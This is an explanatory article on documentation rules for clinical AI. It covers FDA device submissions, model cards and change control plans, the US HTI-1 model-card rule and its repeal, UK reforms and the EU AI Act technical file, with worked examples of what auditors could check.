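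The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists the records the agency would like to see for AI devices. It was issued as draft guidance on 7 January 2025 and appears not to have been finalized. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance plans for fiscal 2026, and MedTech Dive reported that the agency would finish documents on that list only if it had the resources. Even a final version would only make recommendations, but companies have good reason to follow the draft because reviewers can ask for any missing records.

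### Who reads which records

Three groups of people read a device maker's documents, and each sees a different set.

- FDA reviewers read the confidential submission before the device goes on sale. It covers the data, the model, the study plans and the results.
- FDA inspectors visit the company and read its quality-system records, such as design changes, complaints, faulty products and corrective actions.
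- Hospitals get the labelling, including the manual, and usually a public summary of the submission. The company can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary.

The FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with its quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k), so clearance doesn't show that anyone at the agency has read the company's complaint or change records. For a PMA, however, the FDA must refuse approval if the company's manufacturing controls break those rules. Since February 2026 the rules have consisted largely of ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device makers. A hospital may not find a public summary of a 510(k), because the company can instead file a statement promising to give the information to people who ask for it.

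### What goes into the submission

The draft guidance explains what each part of the file should include and why. The right-hand column gives examples of faults a reviewer could find.

| Record | Recommended contents | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | Inputs, users, place in the clinical workflow, and any settings that users can change | Hospitals can choose an alert threshold that nobody tested |
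| Data management | Sites, dates, cleaning, labelling, and how the company kept test data away from the developers | All the patients with the disease had their scans on the same machine |
| Model description | Architecture, features, training settings, thresholds and any pre-trained model | The company chose the threshold after seeing the test results |
| Validation | A study plan with pass marks set in advance, a count of every enrolled patient, and results by subgroup | Patients with awkward results disappeared from the count |
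| Risk management file | Hazards, including users misunderstanding the output, and the control for each | The only control is a sentence in the manual |
| Monitoring plan | How the company will detect a fall in performance and respond | Nobody would notice if a hospital changed its scanners |
| Cybersecurity | Controls on access to data, and tests with malformed inputs and simulated attacks | A corrupted file produces a normal-looking result |
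| Labelling | Data, performance, known limitations, and instructions for installation and use | The manual omits a group for which the model does badly |

The FDA wants manufacturers to describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one, a level of detail that few public documents approach.

The agency is also stricter than EASA about test data. It says test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Using separate sites would have prevented the leak in the lung scan example unless a patient had attended two of the hospitals. Companies may clean their training data, but they should process test data only as the device would in real use, because a company could otherwise raise its score by deleting blurry scans.

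Reviewers also need to know how the version the company tested differs from the version it will sell, partly to find out whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test results. For software that helps doctors read medical images, the main evidence is typically a study comparing doctors' performance with and without the software, because the model's score alone doesn't show whether doctors will ignore its correct warnings or accept its wrong ones.

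The FDA's recommendations on subgroups are weaker. Unless the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, its study need not include enough patients from that subgroup to reach a firm conclusion about it. The FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients".

Monitoring plans have a similar gap because the agency generally doesn't require one in a 510(k) submission, though it may make one a condition of a PMA or a requirement for a new type of device under De Novo. The company should still have a plan in its quality system, where an inspector could ask for it.

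### The example model card, field by field

The FDA suggests that companies put a model card in the labelling and the public summary, but doesn't require one. Its draft guidance includes an example 510(k) summary with a completed card for a fictitious product that analyses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and reports whether "Disease X" is likely.

| Field | Entry on the example card | What an auditor could ask |
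|---|---|---|
| Device information | Version 1.0.1, December 2023, convolutional neural network | Did the study test this version? |
| Users and indications | Healthcare professionals; patients above 22; an aid to screening, not a diagnosis | Does this include patients with pacemakers, whom the study excluded? |
| Workflow and benefit | Helps to decide on follow-up where heart imaging may not be available | Did the study include any patients like that? |
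| Data type | Ten-second recordings from four models of ECG machine | What happens with a fifth model? |
| Reference standard | An echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound) within 30 days | Who read the ultrasounds, and how often did readers disagree? |
| Validation | 25,000 patients from five US health systems, the exclusions, and four measures with 95% intervals | How many patients did the exclusions remove? |
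| Non-clinical testing | The company tested usability, cybersecurity and software | What were the results? |
| Risks | Wrong follow-up after a false result; over-reliance; only 10% of patients under 40 | Which other groups were small? |
| Deployment and monitoring | A one-month trial at each site, then an automatic performance check every six months | How would the software learn about cases it missed? |
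| Computing resources and software quality | Blank | Why? |
| Development | 30,000 patients from hospitals A and B, and the development scores | Did A and B also supply test patients? |

Cards that appear outside the public summary should also give the device's authorisation status and file number.

The validation field lists a sensitivity (the share of real cases that the software flags) of 84%. The specificity, or the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, is 83%. The positive predictive value, or the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 55%. That last figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. In the study, 20% of patients had it. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would flag 168 of the 200 who are ill and 136 of the 800 who aren't, so 55% of the 304 flagged patients would have the disease. If only 2% of the 1,000 had the disease, the software would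 flag about 17 ill patients and 167 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value would be 9%.

A hospital could well be in that position. Everyone in the study had an echocardiogram, presumably because a doctor had a reason to order one, but the card recommends the software for places without heart imaging. The card gives the 20% share for the training data but not for the validation study, so readers have to find the study's figure in the rest of the summary.

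The summary has several other facts that the card lacks, including results by race, age, ECG machine and hospital. The positive predictive value ranged from 51.4% at one hospital to 57.9% at another. The card has a warning about patients under 40 (10% of the study, or about 2,500 people), but it doesn't mention Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (0.3%, or about 75 people). If a fifth of those 75 had the disease, the group's reported sensitivity of 83.6% would be based on about 15 cases. Detecting 13 of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 96%. The FDA tells companies to report confidence intervals for subgroups, but its own tables have placeholders for them because the data is invented.

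An auditor would find a worse problem in the table that compares the product with its predicate. The table lists sensitivity as 87% for the product and 82% for the predicate, and presents the product as better. But the 87% comes from the development data. Sensitivity in the validation study was 84%, which reduces the difference from five percentage points to two and falls within the predicate's interval of 78% to 85%.

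The hospital names are also ambiguous. The training data came from hospitals A and B, and the validation sites are called A, B, C, D and E. According to the summary, the two datasets were independent, so A and B may refer to different hospitals in each. Following the FDA's advice to identify each site uniquely and refer to it consistently throughout the submission would have made this clear.

The made-up example is there to show the format, so it would be unfair to judge the agency's reviewers by it. But companies tend to copy examples, and this one has blank fields and a total of 2,500 patients where it should have 25,000. The summary includes the counts of correct and incorrect results, so anyone can recalculate the main percentages and spot the missing zero. Readers can't do this with the card alone, so they couldn't tell if its four percentages were wrong.

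### Updating a model under a change control plan

A company normally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with retraining, this could mean a submission for every update. A change control plan, included in the original submission, lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance.

The current edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) came out on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Unlike the guidance on submissions, it is final. The plan has the same three parts as in the FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows:

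- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and update procedure for each change.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

Suppose the maker of the ECG software has an authorised plan for adding support for new ECG machines. The plan's protocol requires a test on 2,500 new patients, 500 of them with Disease X, from three hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity must be at least 80% on the new machine, and sensitivity on the four old machines must not fall by more than one percentage point. The company retrains the model with recordings from the new machine, E. The new version detects 425 of the 500 cases (85%,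 with an interval of 82% to 88%) and does as well as before on the old machines. If it passes the protocol's other tests, the company can release it without seeking new authorisation from the FDA.

The company must make the change under its quality system, and the FDA expects it to document there both the change and the analysis behind it. An inspector who came a year later might look for these records:

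| Record | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|
| The authorised plan, with its version number | Whether the plan covers new ECG machines, and whether the company followed the version that the FDA authorised |
| List of test patients and hospitals | Whether any of the hospitals also supplied training data |
| Training record | Whether the company changed anything besides adding machine E |
| All test results, including failures | How many retrained models the company tried on the same 2,500 patients before one passed |
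| Analysis and signed approval | Whether someone compared the change with the plan before the release |
| New label and version history | Whether users can find the new performance figures and the data behind them |
| Delivery records | Which hospitals have the new version and which still run the old one |

The failed results deserve particular attention because the winning model's report would not show that the company had tried nine others on the same patients.

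Lowering the age limit to 16 would probably need a new submission, because this plan covers only ECG machines. Releasing the machine E update after it had failed to meet the protocol's pass mark would probably need one too. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition of the guidance includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding about changes.

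Hospitals can see part of the manufacturer's plan for updating a device. The FDA recommends that manufacturers mention the plan on the label, so that users know an update may change the device's performance, inputs or use. The public summary should outline the planned changes, the tests and the criteria for passing them, and how the company will tell users about each update.

A badly designed plan could let a device get slowly worse. If the plan allows each update to lower sensitivity on the old machines by one percentage point, five updates could each pass and together lower it by five points. Measuring each update against the version that the FDA originally authorised would be safer. The FDA already requires a competitor that names the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless a later version has received its own clearance.

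### When the device maker buys the model

All of this assumes that the company knows how its model works and decides when the model changes. That may not be true of a device built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model supplied by another company. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions on topics including risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring and AI agents. The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October.

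According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper ties risk to how strongly the software directs a user towards an action (or takes the action itself) and how much harm a wrong output would cause. MedTech Dive reports that the agency is considering benchmarks because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test fully.

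The January 2025 draft calls for a company that uses a pre-trained model to specify the dataset behind it. A company that rents access to a commercial chatbot model usually can't do this, or describe the model well enough for somebody else to build an equivalent, because the supplier keeps the information secret. The supplier may also control behaviour that matters for safety. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) gives refusals, content policies, output format and version control as examples.

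The FDA suggests a foundation model master file. The supplier would voluntarily send confidential information about the model directly to the agency, and reviewers could consult it when a device maker submitted a product that used the model. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), compares this to how the agency handles drug capsules. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its recipe with the drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

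The comparison is useful, but it fails when the product changes. A drug company can keep a sample of the capsules it tested, whereas the supplier of an online model may replace it overnight. The file would also help only the reviewer, one of the three groups of readers. The device maker and the hospital would know no more than before, and an inspector at the device maker's offices would find no copy. Because filing would be voluntary, the most secretive suppliers could decline.

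According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself. The device maker therefore has to answer for a component it can't fully describe, but the supplier of a general-purpose model can't reasonably document how the model will behave in hundreds of medical products that other people design.

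The sensible division is probably for the supplier to document the model's training and every change of version, and for the device maker to document the finished product's behaviour. Take a device that drafts radiology reports. Its maker can't list the training data, but it can keep these records:

- a contract that requires notice of changes and lets the maker stay on a fixed version
- the version identifier that the supplier returned with each draft report
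- the results of running the same 500 test scans every night
- a decision, with a name and a date, on each new version

The nightly test matters because the supplier provides the version identifier and could change a content filter without updating it. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because generative models can word the same finding differently from one night to the next. The maker would have to compare clinical errors, such as missed fractures, instead of looking for any change in the text.

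### Planned reforms in the UK

Britain is rewriting its rules for medical AI. On 10 September 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published an independent commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Its 44 recommendations cover regulation over a product's whole life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that people want assurance that "accountability remains clear" when hospitals introduce AI.

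The UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first priorities and next steps for each. Acceptance is a policy commitment, so manufacturers' legal duties will change only when new rules or guidance put the recommendations into effect.

New British rules could usefully require a record of which software version produced each result. In the US, devices covered by the FDA's identification rules carry a unique identifier on the label, and the company must issue a new one for each new version or model. But if a hospital has updated the software since it analysed a patient's ECG, the label can't show which version was used. The software has to store its version number with every result, along with any settings the hospital can change, such as the alert threshold.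 If the company later finds a fault in one version, the hospital can then list the patients whose results came from it and call them back.

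## The US rule requiring model cards in health-record software, and its repeal

Many predictive tools in US hospitals never go through FDA device review. They come as features of the electronic health record, the software in which staff keep patients' notes, orders and test results. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), wrote a rule for these tools, known as HTI-1. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, describes it as the closest the United States had come to requiring model cards. The rule applied to developers from the start of 2025, and its model-card requirements end on 28 December 2026.

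### What HTI-1 required

ONC has certified health-record software since 2010. Developers can choose not to take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system uses certified software, as do roughly three in four doctors who work in office practices. A condition of certification therefore applies to most of the market.

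HHS (2023) announced HTI-1 on 13 December 2023, and developers had until 31 December 2024 to supply the new information. The rule distinguishes two kinds of decision support. A reminder based on a clinical guideline, such as "book a follow-up within 12 weeks", is an evidence-based intervention and needs only a short list of facts, including its author, funder and date. A tool that learned its rules from data is a predictive intervention, for which the software had to show users 31 facts, called source attributes. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sorts them into nine groups, which the table applies to the hypothetical sepsis alarm.

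| Group | Attributes | Examples | What a hospital could ask about the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funder, type of output | Did a company that sells sepsis tests pay for it? |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users, role in the decision | Does it advise nurses, or order tests by itself? |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks | Does the developer rule out children? |
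| Development data | 4 | Who was in the training data, use of race or age as an input | Were there any maternity patients? |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to reduce bias | Did anyone check the pulse oximeter readings? |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place and who ran it | Did anyone outside the company test it? |
| Performance | 5 | Results on the developer's own data and on outside data | Which of the two does the 85% come from? |
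| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks performance, results on local data | Who would notice a fall in the catch rate? |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool | Will the threshold change without warning? |

The list is good by the standards of published model cards, particularly because it separates the developer's own test data from outside data. However, developers could mark some entries as unavailable, including external validation and performance on outside data. That was reasonable for a new tool, but it meant that a card could meet the rule without any independent evidence that the tool worked. None of the 31 attributes directly required developers to state what label the model had learned to predict, so the developer of the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for medical need could have completed the card without explaining the substitution.

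HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, including risks to its validity, fairness, safety, security and privacy, and to publish a summary of how they did so.

The software had to make the source attributes available in plain language to a limited set of users at each customer hospital, either on the screen or through a link. Those users could also edit the entries, so a hospital could add its own test results. Patients and outside researchers had no right to see the source attributes.

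Private bodies that ONC authorises check software against the certification criteria. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy for a predictive tool, so certification was evidence that the software could display a model card, but not that the alarm caught 85% of cases or that anyone had repeated the vendor's test.

The duty also depended on who supplied the tool. If the record vendor built the sepsis alarm, or included another company's alarm in its product, the vendor had to fill in the card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains in its guidance on testing that the vendor had no such duty if the hospital bought the alarm separately and connected it, even if the alarm used data from the same record and its warnings appeared on the same screen. A nurse could therefore see two risk scores together, only one of which had a card. ONC had proposed that the software should at least indicate when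 another company's attributes were missing, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the agency as saying that it did not finalise this.

### From proposal to repeal

The duties were less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop them in December 2025. The proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the model-card requirements, according to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the change covered both the source attributes and the risk management duty. ONC took comments until 27 February 2026.

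The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It still removed the model card requirement, although ONC cut only 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), makes most of the changes effective 60 days after its publication on 28 October, which is Sunday 27 December. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the repeal, gives the effective date for the model-card changes as Monday 28 December. Both duties therefore still legally bind developers in early December, but developers have little reason to improve a card that will become optional within weeks.

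### The agency's reasons and its evidence

Nonalgorithmic summarises three reasons ONC gave in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care already cover the safety and fairness of algorithms. In the proposal, ONC had also said it was unfair to put duties on certified developers when other technology companies selling similar tools had none.

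In the proposal, ONC wrote that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes. It also said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. The news site Healthcare Dive quotes ONC as finding no public evidence that model cards had improved patient care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a faulty algorithm or test one on local data.

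Both statements may be true, but they don't establish that nobody used the cards. Any record of who opened a card would be in a hospital's or vendor's logs, which neither would normally publish. A hospital that decided against a tool after reading its card would have even less reason to say so. The rule had also been in force for less than a year, which is little time to design, run and publish a study. ONC could have asked a few large vendors to count how often customers opened the cards.

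ONC's argument still has some merit. When it wrote HTI-1, it predicted savings and benefits from transparency, so it was fair to ask whether they had appeared. Its remark also covered administrators, so it had considered that people other than doctors and nurses might read a card.

HHS expects the final rule to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). That figure covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria that ONC removed, so it can't be used as the cost of the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade group, welcomed several of the changes in general terms but did not mention the cards.

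The complaint about unequal treatment was probably ONC's best argument. A company that sold a sepsis alarm separately could avoid a duty that applied to a record vendor with an identical alarm. California replied that the agency should not regulate to the "lowest common denominator", and that standards for certified software influence the rest of the industry. But ONC's certification programme covers only the developers who join it, so the agency could not have ended the unequal treatment by extending the duty to everyone.

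### Who the cards were for

A large majority of the public comments on the model-card proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the cards mattered most to the hospital staff who buy tools, approve them and investigate safety problems.

The meaning of a count of openings depends on who the card is for. Suppose the sepsis alarm sounds 40 times a day, or 14,600 times a year. No nurse has time to open the card during an alert, but each of the eight members of the hospital's AI committee reads it once before the purchase. If the committee learned from the card that nobody had tested the alarm on maternity patients, and kept it switched off on the maternity ward, those eight openings would have affected every maternity patient in the hospital, even though the log would show only one opening for every 1,825 alerts,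 which looks like a failure.

ONC itself had encouraged people to judge the cards by their usefulness to clinicians. Its handout *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the month before the duty began, told clinicians that they would get information on how tools were developed and tested and how to use them. But few clinicians were likely to read 31 entries during a shift.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent ONC the most detailed of the opposing arguments described here. In 2022, his office had asked hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were fair and generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta added that health care providers had confirmed to his office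 that they needed clear information from vendors.

The letter from the California Department of Justice also cites the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others that promotes its own model card. In March 2025 CHAI collected more than 150 responses from members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important.

This is decent evidence that hospitals wanted the information, but not that they used the cards. California began its inquiry more than two years before the requirement applied. CHAI surveyed people who had already joined an organisation concerned with trustworthy AI, and people can rate transparency as important without reading the cards. Neither side cited a study that followed hospitals' use of source attributes while the rule was in force.

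California had a stronger case in disputing that other rules make the cards unnecessary. The federal nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health care providers, including hospitals, to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. The vendors have this information, and HTI-1 required record vendors to disclose it. After the repeal, hospitals still have the duty but no federal right to the information they need to meet it.

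FDA review has gaps too. California's letter describes a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. The University of California San Francisco reported that the model led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients. US law generally excludes software for administrative tasks such as scheduling from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA would not have examined it. It is harder to establish what share of health-record tools falls outside FDA review, so it is difficult to judge how much protection the repeal removes.

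Bonta conceded that some providers had trouble using the cards, but suggested improving them rather than repealing the requirement. The letter cites a 2024 settlement between Texas's attorney general and a developer over false claims to health care providers about its products. A card can also contain false claims, but if it were signed and dated, an investigator would at least have a specific statement to test.

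### An experiment nobody ran

HTI-1 could have provided unusually good evidence on whether documentation helps people find problems. It required health-record vendors to supply model cards for their own tools but not for other companies' tools in the same hospitals, so researchers could have compared the two groups.

Suppose hospital committees rejected or restricted 10% of the record vendors' tools in 2024, before the duty applied, and 18% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for separately bought tools rose from 10% to 12%, perhaps because hospitals were becoming more careful about AI in general. The estimated effect of the cards would be

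(18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6 percentage points.

With 100 tools in each of the four samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points, so the cards might have had no effect. Researchers would need about 460 tools in each sample to distinguish a 6-point difference from chance, so they would have to pool records from many hospitals. They would also need to check whether the committees' decisions were right, because a committee that rejects more tools may be rejecting good ones whose vendors wrote honest cards.

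Without measurements like these, HTI-1 can't show whether compulsory cards improved audits. It is better evidence that a hospital's access to the information it needs to check a vendor's claim can depend on a federal rule, in this case one that took about a year to start and lasted less than two years. The repeal gives researchers another chance to measure the effect of the cards. A group of hospitals could record which cards exist before 28 December, then track which ones vendors withdraw or stop updating and whether the hospitals' own reviews get worse.

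### Contracts and voluntary cards

Vendors can keep the cards after the repeal, and some probably will, since they have already done the work. But they won't have to correct a card when the model changes. A hospital would be wise to save dated copies now so it can later compare what the vendor promised with what the tool does.

For new purchases, Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a term of the contract and requiring them again with every model update. A contract can also correct the weaknesses of the federal list. For the sepsis alarm, a hospital might ask for:

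- the definition of a sepsis case, and who labelled the training data
- the number of cases behind every percentage, for each group of patients
- notice before the vendor changes the model or the threshold
- the right to test the alarm on the hospital's own patients and publish the results

These terms would bind any vendor that signed, even if HTI-1 had never covered its product. A large hospital chain can probably get them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody on staff to read the answers. Small hospitals would benefit if larger buyers agreed on standard terms, since a vendor that has written a card for one customer can give it to others with little extra work.

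CHAI's applied model card could serve as the standard form. Like the federal card, it resembles a food label and lists details such as intended uses, known risks and performance. According to California's letter, CHAI introduced the card in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente. The letter does not state how many tools had completed cards or what the hospitals did with them. The card is voluntary, so a vendor with poor results can decline to fill it in unless a buyer insists.

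The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) offers another free template. It wrote its first "Model Facts" label for a real sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes a later update that covers all 31 federal attributes. Anyone may copy and adapt the template, so hospitals can keep using the federal list after the government drops it.

Because the repeal also ends the risk management duty, hospitals have to monitor the tools themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to log the alerts that staff override, the outputs that reviewers reverse and the time each review takes. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit showed that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share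 rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. If the staff left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that it had not, or about 58%, a rate that could be measured only after the launch and so could not have appeared in a model card written before it.

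## The EU AI Act's technical file

While the United States drops its model-card rule, the European Union is preparing to enforce a much broader duty to document AI. Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must keep a technical file, the records that a regulator or assessor uses to judge whether the system complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus, sets the start of this duty at 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

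### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The relevant laws cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things. The hypothetical sepsis alarm would count because EU device law requires an outside assessment of software that guides treatment when a mistake could kill.

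Annex III of the Act lists additional uses of AI that count as high-risk even if the AI is not part of a regulated product. One is critical infrastructure, where AI is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Another is the triage of emergency patients.

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count. But under draft European Commission guidelines, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, calling a product a "performance optimiser" doesn't exempt it if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard. Software that saves electricity at a waterworks could therefore be high-risk if a fault could send untreated water to homes.

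The laws for aircraft and road vehicles are in Section B of the Act's list of product laws. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in that section, so neither the runway detector nor the driverless taxi will need this technical file. The EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each sector's rules instead. For aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes those rules. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

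Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that EU device law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even those in high-risk classes. AI inside such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, and its maker does not have to produce a technical file. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, want legislators to fix this urgently.

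### Article 11 and Annex IV

The European Commission's published text of Article 11, which includes the Omnibus changes, requires the provider to write the file before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements clearly enough for an authority or assessor to judge. A medical device maker writes a single file that covers both the AI Act and device law.

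Annex IV lists the technical file's minimum contents in nine items. The right-hand column of the table below shows how much of each item the maker could copy from a model card in Mitchell and colleagues' format and a datasheet in Gebru and colleagues' format.

| Item in Annex IV | What the file must contain | What a model card and a datasheet supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, links to other software, user interface, instructions for use | Partly filled: the card has the developer, version and intended use |
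| 2(a) Development | The steps taken, and any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies | Partly filled: the card has the type of model |
| 2(b) Design | The system's logic, the main choices and the reasons for them, what it optimises for, trade-offs | Partly filled: the card gives reasons for the decision threshold |
| 2(c) Architecture | How the software components fit together, and the computing resources used | Empty |
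| 2(d) Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data, and the training methods | Nearly filled: the datasheet has everything except the training methods |
| 2(e) Human oversight | The measures people need in order to supervise the system and interpret its output | Empty |
| 2(f) Planned changes | Changes the provider decided on in advance, and how the system will still comply after them | Empty |
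| 2(g) Testing | Test data, measures of accuracy and robustness, possible discrimination, test logs, signed and dated reports | Partly filled: the card has the data, measures and results, but no logs or signed reports |
| 2(h) Cybersecurity | Protective measures | Empty |
| 3. Operation and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable side effects, oversight, input requirements | Partly filled: the card has results by group and known limits |
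| 4. Choice of metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | Filled by the card |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of how the provider finds and controls risks | Empty, apart from the card's list of risks |
| 6. Change history | Changes to the system over its life | Empty, apart from corrections to the dataset |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed account of the alternatives | Empty |
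| 8. Declaration | A copy of the signed EU declaration of conformity | Empty |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The system for checking performance in use, including the monitoring plan | Empty |

By this count, the two documents fill or nearly fill two of the 16 entries and part of another five. Someone else might score a few entries differently, but most of the file would still be missing. Yang and colleagues write in *PASTA* that existing AI documentation templates concentrate on technical capabilities rather than legal obligations. The FDA submission described earlier matches the file much more closely because it has sections on risk management, cybersecurity and monitoring.

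Item 2(d) of Annex IV calls for "data requirements in terms of datasheets" that explain how the provider trained the model and which data it used. The annex doesn't name a format, so a provider could use Gebru and colleagues' questions, a Healthsheet or its own template. The provider would also have to describe the training, because an ordinary datasheet covers only the data.

Item 2(b) could expose faults that most other formats miss. The developer of the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for medical need would have had to write down what the system was optimising for. The sepsis alarm's maker would have to explain why it set the threshold at 0.6.

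Item 2(g) requires "all test reports", which ought to include those for the nineteen versions of the alarm that scored worse than the one selected. A maker might argue that those versions were different systems, and the annex is unclear on this point. Neither the annex nor the model card template requires the number of cases behind each percentage.

Item 2(f) resembles the FDA's change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the file at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

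### Data, logs and monitoring

The technical file documents work that other articles of the Act require. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must state what it assumes the data measure. For example, a developer who used cost as a measure of need would have to state that assumption.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the law firm Taylor Wessing says the logs must be kept for at least six months. According to *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must keep the technical file, its quality management records and any decisions by assessors for ten years after the system goes on sale. If a patient's family complains a year after a sepsis alarm missed a case, an investigator could still read how the company designed the alarm, but the log of what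 the alarm did that night might be gone unless another law or the hospital's own policy required it to be kept longer.

The hospital receives the instructions for use, not the full technical file. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and, where relevant, explain how to read the logs. They are also part of the file, so an assessor can check whether the provider told the hospital the same thing it told the regulator.

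After the sale, the provider has to collect data on how the system performs and check that it still complies. The file has to include the plan for doing this. The original Act would have made a standard template for the plan compulsory, but under the Omnibus the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Who checks the file

Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. Jacobs and colleagues explain that nearly all the uses in Annex III go through "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management system and technical file, then declares that the system conforms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) breaks this assessment into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the datasets were of high quality. No outsider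 has to read the file before the system starts controlling a power grid, a surprisingly light check given that a failure could cut power to a city's hospitals.

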